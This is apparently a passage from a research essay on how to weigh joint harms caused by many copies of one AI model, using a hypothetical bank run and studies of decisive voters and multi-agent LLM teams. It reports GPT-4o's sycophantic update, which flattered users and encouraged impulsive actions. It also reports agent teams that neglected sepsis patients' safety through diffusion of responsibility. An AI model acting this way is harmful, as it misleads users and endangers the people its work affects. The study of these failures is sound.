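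Another way is to break the event into a chain of likelier steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) does this for harmful outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For example, a one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance given the one before. If the steps can be estimated independently, about 32,000 trials are enough to estimate the event's probability with an error of 10%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead spends more of its samples on partly written answers that seem likely to end in the rare output. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small set of test queries to the much larger set a model will receive after release.

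The language-model methods estimate how often a single model does something unusual. At the bank, each withdrawal is ordinary and only the exact total is rare, so a developer can count near misses, as election forecasters do. If every total is equally likely, between 49.5% and 50.5% of the copies withdraw on about 1% of simulated days. Measuring that 1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 simulated days. Dividing the 1% by the 10,000 totals in the range gives one in a million, with a ten-thousandth of the simulated days needed to count the exact total directly.

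Sampling error is then no longer the main problem, but the simulator also has to be realistic. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated a bank with fifteen language-model depositors. Without any mechanism for making commitments, the bank failed in 77% of runs. It failed every time with four of the seven models they tested but sometimes survived with the others, so a developer would have to repeat the test for each new model.

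The results can also depend heavily on details that are hard to measure. In the simulations in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026), the risk that a run spreads to other banks rises sharply once the rate at which information spills over reaches about 0.10. Rajan and Ruaño present their work as a proof of concept, not a calibrated forecast. A developer that put the rate at 0.08 when it was really 0.12 could get a precise but badly wrong estimate of p.

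### Knowing the threshold

A developer might also try to find out exactly how many withdrawals the bank can survive. This doesn't help a copy that has no idea what the others will do, because its chance of being decisive is 1 in a million wherever the threshold is. It is more useful when the copies can predict one another. If they know the threshold only to within a standard error of 2 percentage points, the effect is the same as a shared shift of that size, so they settle at 43.1%. Learning the threshold exactly would let them move up to 49.78%, worth about $3.6 million in extra gains and avoided losses.

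That is only $3.60 per copy, so it matters who pays. If every copy spent $5 on its own investigation, the cost would exceed the benefit. One investigation for all of them could be well worth it. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, reach a similar conclusion about groups that must contribute enough to prevent a disaster. In their model, a player should contribute if

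r × Piv > c,

where r is the chance of losing everything if the group fails, Piv is the chance that the player's contribution is decisive, and c is its cost as a fraction of what the player owns. Learning the threshold can never be worth more to a player than the cost of contributing. When players share the information with their group, cooperation takes hold at lower levels of risk.

Experiments with people show how much the precision of information can matter. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, asked groups of ten students to buy chips towards a shared target. If a group missed the target, each member lost €15. When the target was known to be 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. When it could be anything from 145 to 155, four groups bought enough to be certain of success, and the other six had at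 least a 30% chance. When the range was 140 to 160, every group failed.

The chance of being decisive predicts this change. The more expensive chips cost €1 each and returned 5 cents to the buyer, a net cost of 95 cents. If the group's total is within the narrower range, one more chip has about a 1 in 10 chance of being decisive, so it is worth €1.50 to a buyer who stands to lose €15. With the wider range, the chance is 1 in 20 and the chip is worth only 75 cents.

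These students had a reason to count only their own losses. If they had counted everyone's, the stakes would have been €150, and a chip would have been worth buying even when the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200. An AI copy with the penalty tested here counts everyone's losses, so an uncertain threshold should discourage it less than it discouraged the students.

Better information can also arrive too late. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a ten-round game in which some groups received a more precise estimate of the target halfway through. Three of the ten groups that received no new estimate contributed at least the average target of $120, compared with four of ten given an estimate to within 30% and seven of ten given one to within 10%. With so few groups, the difference between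 the 10% estimate and no new estimate was not statistically significant.

The bad equilibrium remains even when everyone knows the exact threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that when players in their game know the target, contributing nothing is still an equilibrium, because one player cannot reach the target alone. Similarly, a copy that knows the bank will fail at 500,000 withdrawals, and expects 700,000 withdrawals, still has a penalty of almost zero.

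## What happens when copies of one model act alike

Copies of a model all run on the same weights, whereas voters grow up in different families and read different newspapers. Whatever inclines one copy to withdraw its customer's money therefore probably inclines the others too. The safe equilibrium at the bank, where each copy withdraws with probability 49.78%, depends on the copies choosing independently. A shared shift of 2 percentage points in that probability is enough to upset it, and the choices of real copies could be far more correlated than such a shift implies.

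### A shared tendency to withdraw

Let q be the copies' common tendency, the probability that any one of them withdraws. Nobody knows q in advance, because it depends on the weights and on the day's news. A beta distribution is a convenient way to describe this uncertainty. Its density, when the two choices are equally likely overall, is

f(q) = q^(a−1) × (1 − q)^(a−1) / B(a, a).

B(a, a) is a constant that makes the total area 1, and a sets the shape. If a is 1, every value of q is equally likely, which fits a copy that has no idea what the others will do. If a is below 1, the density is lowest at one half and rises towards both ends.

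The smaller a is, the more alike the copies act. If the copies are asked one at a time and s of the first m withdraw, the next one withdraws with probability (s + a)/(m + 2a). The first copy therefore has a 50% chance of withdrawing. If it withdraws, the probability that the second copy does too is 67% when a is 1, 92% when a is 0.1, and 99% when a is 0.01.

The 1/n law then gives the chance of being decisive, p ≈ f(½)/n, where f(½) is 4^(1−a)/B(a, a). For an a of 0.1, that is 3.48/19.7, or about 0.18. For an a of 0.01, it is 3.94/200, or about 0.02. With a million copies and a loss of $1 billion, the results are as follows (these figures, like the others for the bank, are original calculations):

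| a | Chance that two copies make the same choice | Chance that one copy is decisive | Penalty for withdrawing | Chance that the bank fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 1 in a million | $1,000 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 0.18 in a million | $177 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.02 in a million | $20 | 50% |

The bank is in equal danger in every row, but the penalty falls as the copies become more alike. In the last row the penalty is less than the $50 a customer would gain, so a copy that trusts this forecast withdraws. All the other copies have the same forecast, so they withdraw too, and the bank fails.

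When a is 0.01, there is about a 95% chance that q is either below 1% or above 99%. Ord's lower bound doesn't apply to a distribution like this, with two peaks and very little probability between them. If it did, a 50% chance of failure would mean that p was at least 1 in a million, which is fifty times its actual value.

There is a simpler way to put this. Let d be the chance that two copies make different choices, which equals a/(1 + 2a). When a is small, d is close to a and f(½) is close to 2a, so

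p ≈ 2d/n.

The penalty at the bank is then about $2,000 × d, so it falls below $50 when two copies disagree less than about 2.5% of the time.

### How alike language models are

Researchers have studied similarity in language models' answers more than in their decisions. The largest study of open-ended requests, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), tested more than seventy models on 100 requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor. The researchers collected fifty answers to each request from each model and scored how close the answers were in meaning. Unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average score above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models once produced the same motto word for word.

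Some of this similarity comes from the request, since even two original metaphors about time share a subject. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real repetition.

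Counting ideas shows how alike models' answers are more clearly than scoring similarity does. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from fifteen newer models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, the share was 90.2%. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

A figure like this measures q for one request, but not a, which describes how q varies from one decision to the next. A developer could estimate a by giving the model hundreds of decisions with two options, running each one fifty times, and averaging how often two runs disagree. Two runs disagree 18% of the time if 90% of runs choose the same option, and about 2% of the time if 99% do. The average would therefore fall below 2.5% only if the model's runs were nearly unanimous on most decisions.

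Even that average could be misleading. If every decision split the copies 99 to 1 in one direction or the other, they would almost never divide evenly, and p would be far lower than 2d/n. The developer would also need to check how many decisions divide the copies roughly in half.

Shared mistakes are a better guide than shared metaphors to the kind of joint failure that hurts the town. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

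Agreeing more often than random guessing would predict is weak evidence that models are alike, because some wrong answers look plausible to anyone. But models from the same company agreed more often than others did, which suggests that what they have in common also contributes to the agreement. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all twenty firms used the same ranking from one model, 75% would get none.

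Forecasts matter at the bank because each copy's penalty depends on its guess about the others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations overstate how far the models share mistakes, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular mistake.

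These comparisons are all between different models or between repeated answers from one model, and none involves copies that can move money. They make it plausible that copies would often act alike, but they don't show whether two copies would agree 92% of the time or 99%.

### An update that reached everyone

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behaviour for its users all at once by updating GPT-4o, then the default model. The update made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Three days later, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version.

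In a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The company's automated tests and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

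The episode shows how a change in one set of weights can shift a very large number of conversations in the same direction, with no group of unaffected copies to balance it. The repair worked the same way, so OpenAI did not have to correct each conversation separately. Users did not all get the same words, however, and no threshold was involved.

### What makes copies differ

Copies of a model still differ in what they know. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (Windows on Theory, 2026) points out that copies share no memory, that each has its own context (the text it has in front of it, including its instructions), and that many exist only long enough to do one small part of a larger job. One copy's customer may need cash for a house deposit, while another's has told it to leave the savings alone.

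Such differences help less than they seem to if the remaining copies still act alike. Suppose a fifth of the customers forbid withdrawals and another fifth require them, so the share of copies that withdraw must be between 20% and 80%. The other 600,000 copies follow a shared tendency with an a of 0.01. The probability is spread over a range 0.6 times as wide, so p rises from 0.020 to 0.033 in a million. The penalty rises from $20 to $33, still too little to stop a withdrawal.

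Random sampling is another source of variety. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a million copies with identical prompts each have a 51% chance of withdrawing, about 510,000 will withdraw, but all of them will if the software always picks the most likely option.

Sampling can therefore keep the copies from being unanimous when the model is undecided. It does not reduce the uncertainty about q, because the total from a million separate random choices falls within about 500 withdrawals of the expected total. It also adds little variety when the model strongly favours one option. When Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method meant to increase diversity and set the randomness much higher than usual, 61.2% of the pairs of answers still scored above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues got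 more varied answers by changing the prompt.

A developer could use prompts to vary the copies, for example by telling some to favour caution and others to favour returns. This would help the bank only if the cautious group were large enough and kept following its instructions when the news changed.

### Comparing all copies with none

Policy-level impact avoids the problem of similarity because it doesn't depend on whether any single copy is decisive. If K is the total number of withdrawals the model's copies make, the expected policy-level impact on the town is

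E[L(K)] − L(0).

As before, L is the town's loss. If nobody else is withdrawing, L(0) is zero, and the bank has a 50% chance of failing in every row of the table. The expected impact is therefore $500 million whether a is 1 or 0.01. The customers' expected gain is $25 million, so a developer that compared the two would not release a model with this tendency.

It could look for a better rule instead. For example, each copy could withdraw only if its customer's account number ends in 0, 1, 2 or 3. If the final digits are evenly spread, 400,000 copies withdraw, the customers gain $20 million and the bank survives. The copies don't have to communicate or count withdrawals, because the rule divides them into groups. A penalty calculated for one copy at a time can't favour this rule, since any one copy outside the 40% could also withdraw without endangering the bank.

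The baseline should include customers who would have withdrawn their money themselves if no copy had acted. If there were 300,000 of them, the bank would have survived without the model, so the model is still responsible for the failure when its copies cause it to fail. If there were 600,000, the bank would have failed anyway, and the policy-level impact is zero.

A model's policy-level impact can also be zero when several companies are involved. Suppose three companies' models each manage 300,000 of the accounts, and all 900,000 copies withdraw. If one company had kept its copies idle, the other two would still have made 600,000 withdrawals, which is enough to break the bank. Each model then has a policy-level impact of zero, just as each copy did before. The evidence that rival models make similar mistakes suggests this could happen in practice. A regulator would have to compare what happens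 when all three models act with what happens when none do, which no single company could test.

### Whether a copy can count the others' choices

A developer that changes the weights changes what every copy does, so it can compare policies by what each would cause. A running copy controls only whether it withdraws itself. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether it may still reason about all the copies at once.

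Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects. On this view, p × S is the right measure for a copy, because holding back would not change what any other copy does. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what the agent should expect to happen given that it performs the act. The political scientist Robert Grafstein applied the evidential approach to elections in his 1991 paper *An Evidential Decision Theory of Turnout*. A person's decision to vote is evidence that people like her will vote too. Her candidate is therefore more likely to win if she votes than if she stays home, and the difference can be much larger than one ballot could cause.

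The evidential calculation for the bank is short when a is 1. Before it acts, a copy considers every value of q equally likely. A withdrawal is more probable when q is high, so the density of q given that the copy withdraws is 2q. The probability that q is above one half is then 75%. If the copy holds back instead, it is 25%. The copy should therefore expect a loss $500 million higher if it withdraws. The same method, with other values of a, gives:

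| a | Expected loss that one withdrawal causes | Difference in expected loss between withdrawing and holding back, on the evidential view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $500 million |
| 0.1 | $177 | $883 million |
| 0.01 | $20 | $986 million |

As the copies become more alike, the causal figure falls towards zero and the evidential figure approaches the town's whole loss. An agent that follows evidential decision theory would hold back in every case in the table.

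Causal decision theorists reply that an act can be evidence of something without influencing it. A cough may be evidence of an infection, but suppressing the cough does not cure the infection. Likewise, a copy that holds back may gain a reason to expect that the others will too, without changing what they do.

The evidential reason can also disappear as a copy learns more. In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that people can usually notice their inclinations before they act, so they learn nothing new from the act. If a copy at the bank already knew q, its choice would be no further evidence about the others, and the evidential figure would equal the causal one. A developer could remove its copies' evidential reason to hold back by telling them "70% of you withdrew in our tests."

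A third approach treats copies of a program as a special case. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the procedure it follows, wherever that procedure runs. Two identical calculators in different cities do not affect each other, but if one correctly shows 7 for 3 + 4, so will the other. On this view, a copy at the bank should consider what would happen if its procedure led to a withdrawal everywhere it runs. The copy should not choose as if it controlled things that are only statistically linked to its choice, as an infection is to a cough.

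Deciding which copies follow the same procedure is difficult. They all do if their prompts are identical and there is no random sampling, but two copies with different customers and instructions may share one step of their reasoning and differ in the next. A copy cannot work out how many of the others to include from either the calculators or the beta distribution.

A developer can train a model to follow a good rule without resolving this dispute. The dispute matters more if a copy works out for itself what to do in a situation that training did not cover.

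### Charging the loss once

One objection to making each copy consider the whole town's loss is that it counts the same loss many times. If a million copies withdraw and each gets a $1 billion penalty, the penalties add up to $1 quadrillion, a million times what the town lost.

The exaggeration can lead to bad decisions. For example, a different task might earn each customer $50, while all the copies together cause $100 of damage and no other harm. A copy that weighs the full $100 against its own customer's $50 will refuse. If all million copies refuse, their customers give up $50 million to prevent $100 of damage.

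The mistake is to count the harm for every copy but the benefit for only one. The developer should instead add up both for the policy and subtract the loss once:

U = total gains − μ × total loss.

With a μ of 1, the harmless task scores $50 million minus $100, so the copies should do it. If all million copies withdraw from the bank, the score is $50 million minus $1 billion, or −$950 million. Each copy's equal share is −$950, which is a $50 gain minus a $1,000 charge for the town's loss. The million charges add up to the $1 billion the town lost.

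An evidential reasoner must also count gains and losses in the same way. With an a of 0.01, a copy that withdraws should expect about 980,000 more withdrawals by others than if it holds back. Those withdrawals are worth about $49 million to customers. That gain is far smaller than the extra $986 million of expected loss, so the copy still has a strong reason to leave the money in the bank.

During training, the developer could run many copies in a simulated town and lower the model's score by the loss they cause together, without working out which copy was decisive. The simulation would have to include the bank and enough copies to reach the threshold.

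### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models includes an exercise close to policy-level reasoning. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. They explain that Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices" because so many people write to it.

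In one example, users ask which household chemicals are dangerous to combine. Most are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should answer. Other tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million would do harm. The same reasoning helps when somebody splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

The exercise mainly deals with uncertainty about who is asking. At the bank, all the customers have the same honest purpose, and no single withdrawal would normally hurt anyone. To see the danger, Claude would also have to ask what happens if it grants every request. Askell and colleagues raise related concerns elsewhere, warning that Claude's errors can be duplicated across conversations and that nudging many people towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society.

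But Askell and colleagues also list Claude's counterfactual impact among the factors that determine how much weight a possible harm deserves. This is sensible for freely available information, but it would make the harm one copy does by withdrawing from a bank seem unimportant if the bank is already certain to fail. They want Claude to weigh such factors by judgment, so they don't specify which should take priority.

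Askell and colleagues are stricter about illegitimate seizures of power. These have traditionally needed the help of many soldiers, officials and citizens, and they fail if enough people refuse. Askell and colleagues want Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help. Although this is a threshold outcome, Claude doesn't have to estimate whether its own refusal would be decisive.

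OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), by contrast, treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, which models should not pursue on their own initiative. Models follow a chain of command that determines whose instructions take priority. This suggests that the company, more than any single copy, should work out what all the copies do together. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also aims to prevent serious harm to users and others.

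OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, and calls for good judgment in situations that instructions don't cover. These two values could conflict at the bank. The customer clearly wants the $50, and a copy that considers only its own withdrawal will find almost no harm in it, but a copy that considers the whole policy will find a billion dollars of harm.

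A worked example could show which comparison OpenAI intends. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases.

Developers can also issue narrower rules. Askell and colleagues note that Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions that a single conversation would not reveal, and they allow for specific guidelines based on those patterns. If Anthropic noticed that many copies were about to move money out of the same bank, it could tell them to withdraw only from accounts with numbers ending in 0, 1, 2 or 3. A copy handling one customer's account would have no reason to invent that rule.

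## Experiments on people and AI agents who are unlikely to be decisive

So far, the copies at the bank have acted exactly as their penalty formula implies. People and real AI agents may weigh their chance of being decisive less carefully, or not at all. Economists have tested this in people by varying that chance and recording how the participants act. Researchers have also begun to compare teams of AI agents with single agents, but those experiments do not control each agent's chance of being decisive.

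### Eight people and eight mice

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each if they agreed to the killing of mice. Of these, 124 decided alone, each about a single mouse. The other 128 decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Anyone who agreed received €10, but if even one member agreed, all eight mice died. (They were surplus laboratory mice that would otherwise all have died, which the participants learned only afterwards.)

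Someone deciding alone is certain to be decisive, while a group member is decisive only if all seven others refuse the money. In groups, 58.6% of people took the money, compared with 46.0% of those deciding alone, and all the mice in the sixteen groups died.

A group member's refusal could also save more mice. Someone who refuses when deciding alone saves one mouse for certain, while a group member who refuses saves eight mice if all seven others refuse too. The group member's refusal therefore saves at least as many mice on average if the chance of that is one in eight or more. Straight after the choice, Falk and colleagues asked group members how likely it was that all the others had refused. The median answer was about 10%, so a typical member should have expected a refusal to save about 0.8 mice, nearly as many as a refusal by someone deciding alone.

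The true figure was much lower. Only 41.4% of group members refused, so seven of them picked at random would all refuse about 0.2% of the time, and one more refusal would save about 0.017 mice in expectation. Giving up €10 for that amounts to paying about €600 per mouse. (These expected numbers of mice are original calculations from the published results.)

Members who thought they were more likely to be decisive took the money less often (the rank correlation was −0.54, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Using these beliefs, Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9% of people would take €10 if they were certain to be decisive about eight mice. If so, being in a group has a far larger effect than the raw comparison suggests.

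But the estimate assumes that people's beliefs are unrelated to how much they care about mice. If people who care little expect others to be like them, they will report a low chance of being decisive, and the estimate of 8.9% will be too low. After taking the money, people might also adopt the convenient belief that they were unlikely to be decisive. Falk and colleagues checked for this in a later experiment by asking 87 uninvolved people to predict what others would do. The uninvolved people's average prediction was close to the participants' own, which is evidence against convenient beliefs but doesn't rule out that people judge others by themselves.

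The raw comparison doesn't depend on anyone's reported beliefs, but being in a group may affect people in other ways. For example, a member may take the money to avoid being the only one without it. A minority seemed not to respond to their chance of being decisive, since 17.9% of members who were sure they would not be decisive still refused.

### What people learn from a second round

The later experiment used a charity for children with cancer instead of mice. Each person could keep €10 or give it up so that the charity received €15. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 if all eight gave up the money, and nothing otherwise. Of 121 people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of 120 group members. Every group had at least one member who kept the money, so the charity received nothing from the groups.

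Falk and colleagues then announced a surprise second round. The group members first learned whether anyone in their group had kept the money. This time 70.8% kept it, while the share among people deciding alone rose by less than one percentage point. Group members whose estimate of their own chance of being decisive had fallen were more likely to keep the money in the second round, though they still overestimated that chance.

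Experience therefore made people's beliefs more accurate and their conduct worse. Falk and colleagues calculate that almost everyone who weighs consequences would have taken the money if everyone in the mouse experiment had held accurate beliefs. The penalty at the bank has the same weakness.

In a third version, 240 people chose one after another and could see the earlier choices in their group. About 32% of those who chose while the donation was intact kept the money, compared with about 95% of those who chose after someone in their group had kept it. Only two of the thirty groups saved their donation.

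### Laboratory elections

The experiments with mice and donations gave people a moral reason to hold back. Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation?*, tested what people do when only money is at stake, using elections with 3, 9, 27 or 51 voters. According to Palfrey (2005), in *Laboratory Experiments in Political Economy*, each voter was privately given a randomly chosen cost of voting, and all members of a party gained equally if it won. In some elections one party had one more member than the other, such as 26 against 25, and in others it was twice as large, such as 34 against 17.

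Turnout fell as the electorate grew, and it was higher when the parties were nearly equal in size. It was also generally higher in the smaller party. All three results match the theory that people vote when their chance of being decisive is high enough to make voting worthwhile. A vote matters only if the voter's side would otherwise be tied or one vote behind. If both parties turned out at the same rate, the smaller one would be one vote behind more often, so its members would have more reason to vote.

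The theory was less accurate about the amount of voting. People voted more than it predicted in large electorates and less in small ones. Levine and Palfrey explain this with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, especially when the two options are worth nearly the same. Such mistakes raise turnout where the theory predicts it will be very low.

An earlier experiment by Schram and Sonnemans, which Palfrey also reviews, found that size had almost no effect on turnout among electorates of 12, 14 and 28. In winner-take-all elections, turnout started near 50% and fell to about 20% with practice. Palfrey thinks these results are weak evidence about the effect of size because the game had several equilibria and the players had to guess which one the others would follow. Levine and Palfrey chose the voting costs so that there was only one equilibrium.

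### Telling voters that a race is close

Researchers can't change a voter's chance of being decisive in a real election, but they can change what she believes about it. *One in a Million* (Gerber and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment during the 2010 elections for US state governors. The researchers asked voters how close they expected the race to be, showed them a poll suggesting either a close race or a clear win, and asked again. The polls changed voters' estimates, though voters overestimated the chance of a very close result. Their beliefs about closeness had no effect on whether they voted. A much larger randomised trial in 2014 also found little relationship between the polls people saw and turnout.

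Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, report the opposite result. They criticise earlier field experiments that compared a message about closeness with one about something else, because the wording might affect turnout in ways unrelated to closeness. The effect of perceived closeness on turnout is still disputed, but it seems much less dependable than the effect of beliefs in the mouse experiment.

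One reason may be the size of the chances. A group member in Bonn could think the chance of being decisive was 3% or 50%. A voter who learns that a race is close might raise her estimate from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million. Both of her estimates are too small to affect her plans if she counts only her own gain, but if she counts everyone's benefit, a tenfold rise should sometimes be enough to make her vote. The results of Gerber and colleagues therefore suggest that few people decide whether to vote by multiplying the chance of being decisive by the benefit to everyone, though they don't show that this would be a bad way to decide.

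People in these studies tended to overestimate their influence. Palfrey describes a similar error in experiments where a group wins a prize if enough members contribute. The players behaved as if the others were more generous than they were. This optimism can help a group because it keeps some people contributing who would stop if they knew the true odds.

### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

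Language-model agents can also behave worse in a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine copies of the same model, one as project manager and eight as programmers. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran most combinations of model and team about thirty times.

In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The researchers asked for a program that treated at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program can do both, because treating 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients brings the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose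 between saving lives and meeting the cost limit.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A test on one job is therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same model will do on another.

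To find out why the teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored an average of 24.1 points higher than teams, but only 3.9 points higher among runs that were alike on these three measures. This fits what Srinivasan and colleagues call diffusion of responsibility, in which agents keep to their own part of the job and leave problems with the whole to others. The three measures explained much less of the gap in the news job.

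The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgments. Srinivasan and colleagues limited this risk by requiring a quotation as evidence for each behaviour.

Diffusion of responsibility differs from a low chance of being decisive. The mice in Bonn could live only if all eight people refused, but one programmer could often have made the sepsis program safer by changing it. That change would have been decisive if nobody else was going to make it, yet the agents failed to act.

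Neither telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety nor having the agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification for everyone was the most reliable remedy. The same combination worked best when teams of eleven or twelve agents wrote consulting proposals. Srinivasan and colleagues note that a 2025 theoretical paper by Naumov and Tao reached a similar conclusion, that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent diffusion of responsibility.

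### Agents that share a budget

All the agents in those teams worked towards the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different user but draw on a shared resource, as the copies at the bank do. It compared these teams with a single coordinator acting for all the users, in 77 scenarios and with up to five models.

In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent run jobs overnight on a shared computing budget too small for all the jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value when they could message one another and 7% when they could not, compared with 64% for a coordinator. Claude Sonnet 5 teams achieved 12% with messages and 2% without, compared with 32% for a coordinator.

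Many agents in the larger teams never acted. The share that acted at least once fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. That is a change from about 2.6 active agents to 1.6 for Sonnet 5 and from 3.3 to 4 for GPT-5.6-sol, so teams four times as large had roughly the same number of active agents.

This resembles the fall in turnout in larger elections, but the cause may be different. An agent that ran its own user's jobs helped that user whatever the others did, so it had a reason to act even in a team of sixteen. The larger teams also had different jobs and budgets. Paliskara and colleagues found that adding a team lead improved the results at every size, which suggests the problem was partly that no agent took charge of setting priorities.

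Other failures had more practical causes. When agents arranged group meals and trips, one user's request usually reached the agent placing the order, but often too late for that agent to read it. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 succeeded on 73.1% of the attempts it had previously failed, compared with 45.5% when they reran those attempts without this change. In a simulated clinic with up to 52 agents, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%.

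Neither study varied an agent's chance of being decisive while keeping everything else the same, and neither came close to a million copies.

### Nine agents with the same prompt

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a situation closer to the bank. Nine agents with identical prompts each had to send a job to service A or service B, without seeing one another's choices. A could complete six jobs and B two. The agents didn't know these limits, but they did learn that A had just completed a job. If all nine choose A, three jobs fail and B goes unused.

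In that case every agent is decisive, because any one of them could raise the total from six to seven by switching to B. Agents that knew the capacities could do better by choosing at random. If each picked A with probability 0.81, they would complete 7.29 jobs on average, and none could improve its own chance of success by changing that probability. Reaching the maximum of eight requires a way to make identical agents act differently, such as the account-number rule at the bank.

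A more direct test of the voter's reasoning could give copies of one model the choice that Falk and colleagues gave people. The experimenter would keep the stakes fixed and vary only the number of other copies or the forecast of what they will do. Asking each copy to estimate its chance of being decisive would help show whether it misjudged that chance or decided to ignore it because it was small.

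### Dividing a penalty among robots

The experiments on humans and language models mostly measured what agents do without an explicit penalty for joint harm. Rustagi and Saisubramanian used simulated robots to test their method of dividing blame, which would treat all million copies at the bank alike. The method calculates each robot's share of the blame from its "counterfactual neighbours", which are situations that differ from the actual one only in things in the shared environment that the robot controls, such as the size of the shelf it is carrying.

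Let R be the current joint penalty, R* the largest possible one, and mᵢ the lowest penalty among robot i's neighbours. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the robot's score is

bᵢ = ½ × (R* + R − mᵢ),

and its share of the penalty is R × bᵢ / Σb, where Σb is the sum of all the robots' scores.

Suppose that three robots are in a narrow corridor, two with large shelves and one with a small shelf. The joint penalty is 6 out of a possible 10. If either large shelf were small, the penalty would be 2. (The numbers are invented.)

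| Robot | Lowest penalty it could have achieved | Score | Share of the joint penalty | Penalty for its own effect alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shelf | 2 | 7 | 2.21 | 4 |
| Large shelf | 2 | 7 | 2.21 | 4 |
| Small shelf | 6 | 5 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Total | | 19 | 6 | 8 |

The shares add up to the actual penalty, unlike the penalties for individual effects, which add up to more. But the robot with the small shelf gets a share of 1.58 even though it could not have reduced the harm. Every robot's score is between half of R* and R*, so the most blameworthy robot's share is at most twice that of a blameless one.

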